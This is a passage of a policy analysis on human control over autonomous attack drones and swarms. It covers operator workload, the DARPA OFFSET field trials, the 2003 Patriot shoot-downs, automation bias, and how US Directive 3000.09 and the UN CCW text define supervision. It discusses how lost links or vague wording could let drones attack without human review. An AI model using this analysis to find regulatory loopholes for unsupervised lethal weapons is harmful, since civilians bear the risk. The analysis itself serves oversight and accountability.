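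If the drones need approval, the other six attacks have to wait, and the queue grows by six every minute. The army loses some attacks, but no drone strikes something that nobody has checked. If the drones can attack unless the operator vetoes it, those six attacks go ahead unchecked, even though the operator formally has a veto over all ten.

| Drones | Reports per minute | Checking needed per minute | Share one person can check | Unseen reports per minute |
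|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 30 seconds | all | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 60 seconds | all, without a break | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 90 seconds | 67% | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 150 seconds | 40% | 6 |
| 64 | 32 | 480 seconds | 12.5% | 28 |

These are best cases, because they assume evenly spaced reports. With four drones the operator is busy half the time, so if reports come at random, about half will arrive while the operator is still checking an earlier one. If a drone attacks ten seconds after reporting unless someone objects, some attacks will happen before the operator has looked at the report.

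Suppose one report in ten is of a civilian bus, and the operator recognises every bus they look at. With 20 drones and a rule that treats silence as consent, the drones would still attack six of every ten buses they reported. Each strike uses up a one-way drone, so reports would soon become less frequent, but by then most of the attacks would have happened without the operator's review.

An operator who tried to check every report would have six seconds for each. The pilot in the intercepted FPV recording took about as long but was handling only one drone. Three operators could keep up if the reports came at even intervals. Software could also pass on only the cases it rates as doubtful, but then no operator would check a bus that it had classified as a truck with high confidence.

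### The OFFSET exercises

The best field evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to let one person direct up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots in a town. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman led the two main teams. Teams tested their systems in field exercises, mostly in mock towns on military bases, with the last at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

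Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, report that the Raytheon BBN team's entire fleet at the final exercise was 183 vehicles, 139 in the air and 44 on the ground. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a figure of up to 250 deployed simultaneously. The count of 183 is more reliable because Brown and Adams list their own team's vehicles by type and report that the team had intended to bring at least 250.

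One "swarm commander" directed the vehicles through a virtual-reality display. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and the commander could start all of it or one phase at a time. The commander could also assign a tactic, such as surveying a building. For a building survey, the software picked five drones, one for each side and one for the roof, and each drone planned its own path. Julie Adams, a professor at Oregon State University, compares this to a quarterback choosing a play.

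In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) assessed whether the job overloaded the commander by combining the commander's own ratings with an estimate of workload based on five components. Adams explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that she asked for ratings every ten minutes and used body sensors over about ten days, with more than 100 vehicles deployed at once. The estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, for instance on a day when strong gusts caused trouble for the drones, but usually for only three to five minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. Preparing a play, or ready-made plan, raised the workload, while starting it hardly changed the workload.

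This is good evidence that a trained person can keep over a hundred vehicles usefully employed, though it is much weaker evidence about supervising attacks. Three to five minutes of overload matter little when drones are photographing buildings, but in the twenty-drone example, 30 to 50 possible targets would appear in that time. The study also followed the team's own commander rather than a sample of ordinary soldiers.

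The Northrop Grumman team used a larger swarm. According to Taranta and colleagues, one operator controlled 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, by sketching areas and routes on a map. In one example, nine tactics sent out every available vehicle. A separate commander decided what the swarm should do, and a "health engineer" dealt with faults and the network. The team had divided the work this way to match what one person could handle without overload. These three people ran the swarm from their screens, and about ten others helped on the ground.

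Printed markers stood for enemies, bombs, medics and harmless objects, and the vehicles carried Bluetooth transmitters in place of weapons. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes, an average of one every two seconds. If each check took 15 seconds, one person would need two and a half hours to check them all. Many markers were not possible targets, and software on the vehicles did most of the sorting. A person supervising real attacks would therefore have depended heavily on that software being right.

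In both teams, the human mainly steered the group. The Raytheon BBN commander could start a whole phase of the plan, and Brown and Adams give the example "neutralize the verified hostile". The Northrop Grumman team mostly did reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not reliably enter buildings. Taranta and colleagues describe a possible behaviour in which a robot recognises a danger it cannot escape, abandons its planned move and engages the threat without an operator's involvement.

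### Newer experiments and swarms in combat

Hunt and colleagues tested how sudden changes in a swarm's size affect the person watching it. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy. Adding eight or more lowered it, and removing eight or more raised it.

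The task was simple and involved no attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how many strikes a person could judge. But they suggest that an army should avoid suddenly handing one operator a colleague's drones. This may be hard in war, because a colleague is most likely to drop out when both operators are already busy.

Ukraine has used swarm software in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop small bombs. A person ordered the attack, and the drones then coordinated when each would drop its bombs, so one human approval covered several bombs.

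The unit used three people for work that would otherwise have taken nine, but that is still three people for three drones, far fewer drones per person than at Fort Campbell. The reported combat use is therefore better evidence about sharing out an approved attack than about supervising a large swarm.

American programmes aim for much larger numbers of drones. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced contracts for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported on a $100 million Pentagon prize competition for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a group of drones. Both projects automate the steering, but that does not determine who approves an attack. A thousand drones each sending one report an hour would produce about 17 reports a minute,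 four times what the operator in the example could check.

Aero Center, the company behind the test near Chasiv Yar, plans a battery of 64 interceptors in which a person still takes the last step. This counts as approval, but its value depends on the time available. If one person took 15 seconds to approve each of the 64 interceptions, the last approval would come after 16 minutes. A Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers 48 kilometres in that time. The operator would have to share the work, approve groups of targets or decide much faster.

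A hasty approval is less dangerous when the target really is a Shahed, because nobody is on board. The serious error for an air defence crew is to mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile or drone.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, can recommend targets to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire unless the crew stops it.

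On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

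The crew launched the missile, so under the British account this was a human decision. The crew had one minute, four times the checking time in the twenty-drone example, but they had little to check against except the system that had made the error.

The second case, on 2 April, involved an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The battery kept its launchers on standby as a safeguard. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking that firing would still require a further human decision. But the system was set to engage automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

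In 2005, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, that units did not share a good enough picture of the airspace, and that the Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The panel called for more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training.

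John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the follow-up, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person at the console does not by itself make supervision effective. Operators need enough expertise to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and drills in reacting quickly do not give them that expertise.

Air defenders have a strong reason to want an automatic mode, because waiting for approval can be fatal when a missile arrives in seconds. Patriots also intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles in those weeks, and American policy treats supervised defences of this kind as an exception. But the need for speed is a poor reason to use the automatic mode when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles.

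### Why people accept what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

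The results support both worries about the green squares on a Bumblebee pilot's screen, that pilots will overlook what the software misses and that they will accept its mistakes. But the participants were students rather than trained soldiers, and a single flight simulation cannot give an error rate for drone crews.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or a machine. People who knew a little about artificial intelligence were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were more careful. Training may therefore help, but a short course could lead operators to trust the software more than their understanding of it justifies. CSIS reports that Ukrainian soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

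An experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval and veto. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They either controlled everything by hand, approved each of the software's proposals, or let the software act unless they objected. Approval led to clearly better performance than either alternative. The sample was small and four drones are few for a swarm, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a veto gives the same protection with less work.

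*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) cites findings that performance falls when workload is very low as well as when it is very high, so giving the operator less to do will not always help.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use information theory to estimate how much of an outcome depends on the person and how much on the automation. If an operator almost always accepts the software's recommendation, an observer who knows the recommendation can usually predict the outcome, so the operator's share is small. They find that this share is often small even when the human has major functions, and they call policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading.

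Their model assumes stable conditions and known error rates, and it leaves out time pressure. A person with a low average share can still be valuable. An operator who accepts 99 recommendations and then stops an attack on a school bus has little average influence, but that one refusal matters enormously. The model is most useful as a warning that an approval button does not prove the operator has control.

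### From approval to veto

Ukraine has a strong reason to want each operator to control more drones. CSIS describes taking soldiers out of direct combat as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine, whose enemy has far more troops. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, which could greatly reduce the number of operators needed.

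Speed and jamming also make it hard to wait for a person's approval, since an air defence crew may have only seconds and links often fail near the target. A veto seems to solve all three problems, because the system can continue without waiting for approval.

Even so, the forces under the greatest pressure still mostly require human approval for attacks. According to CSIS, Ukraine eventually wants to automate as much as possible and limit human input to the decision to attack. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators also still have to determine the target before a drone pursues it.

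Part of the reason is that the software is not yet good enough. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets, including tanks, that human pilots could see. Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, says its software identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and may soon match the best pilots. As the software improves, this reason for requiring human approval will weaken, but the legal reasons do not depend on how well pilots or software find targets.

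Hepworth and colleagues favour human command over constant control. This is appealing for large groups of machines because commanders already direct hundreds of soldiers without approving every shot. But commanders can also check beforehand that their subordinates have understood them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe briefings in which subordinates restate the mission in their own words and explain how they will carry it out. Displaying a swarm's planned routes and search areas would help, but it would not show what the swarm's software will identify as a truck.

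When a system changes from requiring the operator's approval to allowing only a veto, the screen can show the same picture and the same two buttons. The only difference is what happens if the operator presses neither. An army could make this change with a software update. Madison and colleagues warn that human control could shrink to supervising machine outputs that people do not adequately understand and cannot meaningfully change. To find out whether a system had been switched from approval to veto, an inspector would have to ask what it does when the operator does not respond.

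### Silence from an operator who cannot be reached

A drone that needs an operator's approval does not attack if the link fails, because no approval arrives. But a drone that attacks unless the operator objects treats a lost link as no objection and goes ahead. Jamming can easily cause this, though it cannot easily produce a valid approval. A person on the loop, who can only object, is therefore out of the loop as soon as the link fails, even if nobody has changed the rules or settings.

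Swarms lose contact with some of their members even without an enemy. At Fort Campbell, the Raytheon BBN team's vehicles needed a direct line of sight to a base station, which buildings and trees blocked. Taranta and colleagues warn that if their central tactics software fails or cannot reach a vehicle, nobody can command that vehicle, so they propose running the software on the vehicles. They had already tested a partner's system that let vehicles out of contact with the operator receive tasks through other vehicles. Such relaying is useful in a search, but in an attack it could let the swarm keep assigning targets to drones that the operator can no longer stop.

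Designers could make the veto depend on a working link by having the control station regularly send each drone a short signal. A drone would not start an attack if the signal had stopped. This would restore some protection, but the enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming, which the veto was supposed to avoid. The signal would also show only that the operator could have objected. To show that the operator had looked, the system would have to wait until someone had opened the picture and responded, so attacks would again require approval.

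Losing part of a swarm can make the operator's job seem easier. Suppose jamming cuts off 10 of the 20 drones in the earlier example. The operator now receives five reports a minute instead of ten and can still check four, so they check 80 percent of the reports on the screen instead of 40 percent. The other ten drones still find five possible targets a minute, and if they are allowed to attack unless the operator objects, they attack without anyone seeing a report. Unless the display makes the missing drones obvious, the operator may feel more in control. One participant in Hunt and colleagues' experiment described "a bit of a relief when the number dropped down".

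## The United States' rule for weapons that lose communications

In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that includes a rule for some weapons that lose contact with their operators. The directive binds the American armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. It is not a law, and it does not govern how Ukraine uses American-made drones such as the Hornet.

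Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the rule in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a replacement in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the rule and ordered yearly reviews after that.

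The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans dated 30 November for a new command to run the military's drone efforts, but does not mention the directive. The 2023 edition may still have been in force at the start of December 2026, or a revision may have replaced it.

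### Three categories and one undefined phrase

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that people can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

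The last two categories roughly match a human on the loop and a human in the loop, but the directive does not use those terms, and many people think it requires more than it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an American colonel who worked on defences against drones and believed in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement, and says he was "simply wrong". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may be true of current practice, but neither the 2012 nor the 2023 edition of the directive requires it.

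The definitions also overlap, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone although an operator makes the final decision on each attack. According to a flow chart in the 2023 edition, such a weapon does not need the senior review if its users intend to use it only semi-autonomously. Commanders need specific approval to switch to autonomous use later, but the switch would not require any change to the drone.

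Both editions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines the phrase. According to Just Security, a 2016 American statement to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately open, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A commander who sends a weapon to search empty desert might exercise enough judgment at launch, while the same decision over a town might fall short. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes a breach very hard to prove.

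### Lock-on after launch, on a condition

Both editions count "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous only if crews rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" are those an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the space in which the seeker can find a target.

Searching a field where a scout has just seen a lone tank probably meets the condition, but probably not if the search happens an hour later. A missile such as Brimstone could therefore be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on the next. The condition also sets no minimum probability, so a procedure with a 60 percent chance of finding only the selected tank would satisfy the literal wording if no better procedure existed.

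The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not define "specific target group", so someone could have argued that an operator who chose "tanks of this model" had selected one. The 2023 edition closes this loophole by defining the term as a particular formation of tanks, flight of aircraft or similar group, which excludes a general class of target or a single model of tank.

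### The sentence that disappeared

The 2012 edition set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into uncrewed platforms. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon had to be unable to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could continue towards the truck its pilot had marked, but could not look for another one if that truck drove into a garage.

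The 2023 edition has no such sentence and does not explain the deletion. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Officials may have thought the sentence redundant.

Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to pick a new target when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. The 2012 text barred such designs unless senior officials approved them.

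The 2012 rule also covered behaviour that nobody intended. If a drone lost its link and its tracker jumped from the marked truck to a bus, that arguably breached a specific design requirement. Since 2023 such a failure has come under a general duty to minimise failures, which the glossary explains as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The 2012 rule was also easier to test, because an inspector could cut the link, take away the marked target and see whether the drone attacked something else.

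The Pentagon's 2023 glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a drone is not operator-supervised if jamming can remove the operator's only means of vetoing an attack. It would simply be autonomous, and would lose any exemption that depends on supervision. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon reads its glossary this way.

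### Time, area and asking the operator

A separate clause applies to every weapon under the directive, whether or not it has a link. The 2012 edition required a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it could not, it had to end the attack or "seek" further input from an operator. The 2023 edition also requires the attack to stay within a geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with those intentions, and changes "seek" to "obtain".

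The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters for a drone without a link, because requesting input over a jammed channel satisfies the older wording but not the newer one. Under the newer wording, a drone that cannot keep to its limits and cannot reach anyone must break off the attack.

The 2023 edition also has a weaker standard for testing and training. The 2012 edition required them to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while the 2023 edition requires only "sufficient confidence" that weapons will. No test can guarantee how software will behave in war, so the newer wording is more realistic, but it is also easier to satisfy.

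Neither version requires a drone to stop searching just because it has lost its link. If a commander allows an autonomous drone to search for thirty minutes and jamming starts after one, the drone may keep searching for the other twenty-nine. The directive also sets no maximum search time. The half-hour search of a busy road in the earlier worked example, which had a 77 percent chance of a false match, would satisfy this clause if the commander had intended the search to last that long. Any objection would have to be based on the law of war or the requirement for appropriate judgement.

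### Who has to approve, and who is exempt

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to limits on time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

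Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only equipment, not people, as targets and defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A Patriot battery that intercepts missiles automatically while its crew watches fits this description. The 2023 edition extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, is also exempt.

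The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The 2012 edition did not allow the legal part to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops this exception, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every such weapon. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing, limits on time and area, and human judgement.

Foreign sales go through the ordinary export process. An American company could therefore supply Ukraine with a drone that searches for its own targets, and the directive would not require the senior review unless American forces were also developing or fielding the drone.

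### The text applied to three drones

Suppose American forces wanted to field three attack drones that can each keep operating after the communications link fails. The first follows an object its pilot has marked, the second looks for a chosen type of target at a chosen place, and the third searches an area freely.

| Drone | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a marked object | Semi-autonomous | No |
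| Finds a chosen type at a chosen place | Semi-autonomous if the operator has selected a particular object or group there; otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous |
| Searches an area freely | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The rule is easiest to apply to a drone that follows a marked object, like the TFL-1 drone that NPR saw, because the directive expressly allows a weapon to steer itself to a target that an operator has selected. It is less clear how far the drone may follow that target. In the earlier example, a truck drove about 270 metres before the drone caught it. If that took the truck into a village outside the area the commander had in mind, the 2023 clause would require the drone to break off or check with its operator, while the 2012 clause would have required this only if the chase took too long.

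The drone that searches a place for a type of target resembles those Ukraine's defence ministry has described, which fly to an air defence position and pick out a launcher. If the operator has seen a particular battery there, the battery could count as a specific target group, and the software may choose which of its launchers to attack. If the instruction is "any launcher of this type in this map square", the operator has chosen only a type, so the drone is autonomous.

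The directive does not say when an operator's selection of a target expires. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. An operator did select those tanks, but unless the software can recognise each of them, the swarm is now searching an area for a class of target. The cautious reading is that the operator's selection has expired.

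The drone that searches freely is autonomous, as Harpy and the drones near Chasiv Yar would be. A working video link and a veto would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need both reviews because it is used to attack rather than defend. The directive does not forbid such a drone from searching for people. According to Just Security, a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive weapons of this kind. That may describe what the military has done, but the directive provides a way to approve them.

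A drone with more than one mode needs the review if any mode is meant to work autonomously. If an American unit used its Hornets as the Azov officer described, with the operator only "usually" deciding, it could not call them semi-autonomous.

### Criticism and the Pentagon's reply

Critics object that the rule depends too much on the words "selected by an operator". Under the definition, an operator who clicks on every box the software draws has selected each target. The requirement for appropriate judgement might rule this out, since an American delegation has argued that pressing a button by reflex involves little judgement. But the directive sets no minimum decision time and no limit on the number of drones per operator.

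CSIS sees a related gap in the directive's focus on single weapons. If headquarters software finds a truck, ranks it and proposes it as a target, and an officer approves the target list, the drone that flies to the truck looks semi-autonomous even if the officer barely considered the target. CSIS wants the directive to treat the whole chain of software as a weapon system.

Secrecy makes the review hard to judge. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition an "inadequate response" to the dangers. It cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and asked who decides whether a weapon needs one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the United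 States had built nothing that needed the review by 2019 or had kept its reviews secret. They also cannot tell whether anyone has used the waiver.

Horowitz replied for the Pentagon that the directive is meant to set requirements for all weapon systems and prohibits no particular one. Every weapon under it, including those exempt from senior review, must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and its operators must be trained in what it cannot do. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new edition imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow.

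Review and testing are a good answer to the complaint that the directive bans nothing. A short search around an isolated radar and a hunt for soldiers along a trench are both autonomous attacks, but reviewers can approve one and refuse the other. Testing also protects bystanders from a faulty tracker better than a ban on a category of weapons could. Review and testing work less well for target selection, because no test can determine whether an operator's click reflected a real decision.

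The reply also depends on the department carrying out a separate plan for responsible artificial intelligence, on which the directive relies. Government auditors found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

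### What a revision could change

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary soon after the presidential order. Gallego (2026) credits the 2023 edition with keeping weapons within geographic limits and letting people terminate their use. He asks how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a fast update shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

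A Pentagon targeting manual revised in April 2026 anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. People would then veto attacks rather than approve them, a shift that swarms also encourage. The manual warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it does not amend the directive, under which most attack drones that made this shift would need senior review. A revision of the directive could remove that requirement by widening the exemptions.

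Congress could write its own rules. A Senate committee approved draft limits on autonomous weapons, while a House committee's version mostly left the details to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House passed its defence bill in July 2026 and that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in protest at the war with Iran. In November negotiators were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

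The Pentagon could restore the 2012 sentence on lost communications with little military disadvantage. Drones with target lock could still continue to the object their pilot had marked, and the Pentagon could still send weapons designed to search on their own to senior review. It would help to add how long an operator's selection remains valid after the link fails, because the cases of the scattered tanks and the launcher in the map square both depend on that.

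## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An expert group of its 128 parties drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any one party, including Russia or the United States, can block the United Nations text, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone.

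The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of 18 December 2025, sets out in full what the group had provisionally agreed by then. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report, which the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report contains "elements" for a possible future agreement and is not binding.

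### Paragraph 25: this truck, or any truck

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes the weapons that the elements cover. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", even if a human had set the target's "parameters". The word "parameters" was ambiguous. A planner who enters "trucks" has set a parameter, but arguably so has a pilot who marks one truck on a screen. On a wide reading, rules meant for weapons that search on their own could also have covered a Javelin missile.

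Delegations also argued about which verbs should define these weapons. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Some feared that an army could exclude a weapon from the definition by giving a person a token part in one of the three functions. Sari considers the list of verbs a distraction, because people and machines share in identifying and selecting targets. People decide what a target looks like and how close a match must be, and the software compares that description with what its sensors detect.

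The later drafts dealt with the ambiguity in two sentences. Under the first, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second excludes a weapon if people have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Before the report was adopted, the chair put his understanding of that phrase on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon a category and the weapon determines which objects in that category to attack, the weapon remains within paragraph 25.

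The chair also said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended or its main function is. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them. Applied to the weapons in earlier sections, his explanation gives these results:

| Weapon and mission | What people determined | Autonomous under paragraph 25? |
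|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that can only follow a marked object | One vehicle | No |
| Drones sent after a tank formation that a scout has identified, with no other way of selecting targets | A particular group | No |
| Harpy, or the drones described near Chasiv Yar | A class of target and an area | Yes |
| Drone that can search alone, on a flight where its operator marks a truck | One vehicle | Probably yes, because it can also search |

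The last row is the least certain. An army could argue that the second sentence excludes the drone from the category whenever an operator marks a truck. The chair's emphasis on capability supports the opposite reading, which is the better rule for a drone that may lose its link. Otherwise, a drone that searches only when contact fails would count as an ordinary guided weapon at launch and become autonomous when the enemy jammed its link.

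The Pentagon, by contrast, exempts such a drone from senior review if its users intend to use it only semi-autonomously. The two texts treat target groups similarly, and neither makes clear how long people's selection of a tank formation remains valid if the tanks scatter after a scout has identified them. The chair's explanation does not cover this case.

### Why the difference matters for checking a target

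The law of armed conflict still applies to a weapon that paragraph 25 does not cover. Whether the paragraph covers a weapon matters because it shows how much of the duty to verify a target people can complete before they lose contact with the weapon.

Sari divides that duty into four tasks for the attacker: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on that kind of object, and confirming that this particular object is the one to be attacked. With target lock, the pilot can do all four while the video still works, but an area search leaves the last task to the machine. Sari points out that a person can know rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

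He therefore disagrees with the ICRC, which holds that the attack starts at activation and that people must judge every possible strike then. Sari replies that if the attack is already under way during the search, the duty to keep checking also continues during the search, when only the machine is there to check. This is a real difficulty for the ICRC's position, but it does not follow that a software match satisfies the duty. Sari himself accepts delegation only if the operator can predict how the system will do the job and account for it afterwards.

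Sari gives designers three options. The weapon can return the decision to an operator, make the legal assessment itself, or break off any attack that would raise a question it cannot handle. A drone without a link cannot use the first option. Sari accepts that judging proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems, which rules out the second wherever civilians are present. The third is workable in an empty field, but it requires software that can detect civilians and civilian property. If Bondar is right that Ukrainian drone software cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, a drone using the third option over a busy road would have to break off almost every attack.

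### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law, but it did not define the phrase. As with the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the amount of control required depends on the circumstances, so a commander might need less over open sea than over a town.

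The wording shifted during the final session. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the end of the week, the Turkish delegation was speaking of "control and human judgment", and the American delegation used the same phrase at a preparatory meeting the following week. Because "human" describes only "judgment" in that phrase, a state could argue that a clock or a software boundary provides the control. Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly", according to its transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Once a drone has lost its video link, people can control it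 only indirectly.

Türkiye stated before adoption that these words create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that they should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is surely right on that narrow point, because a rule of constant control would forbid the Javelin and an FPV drone that flies its last 400 metres without video. But the statement sets no minimum level of control. A commander who picks a district and a class of target, and hears nothing more until the drones have exploded, has also exercised some indirect control.

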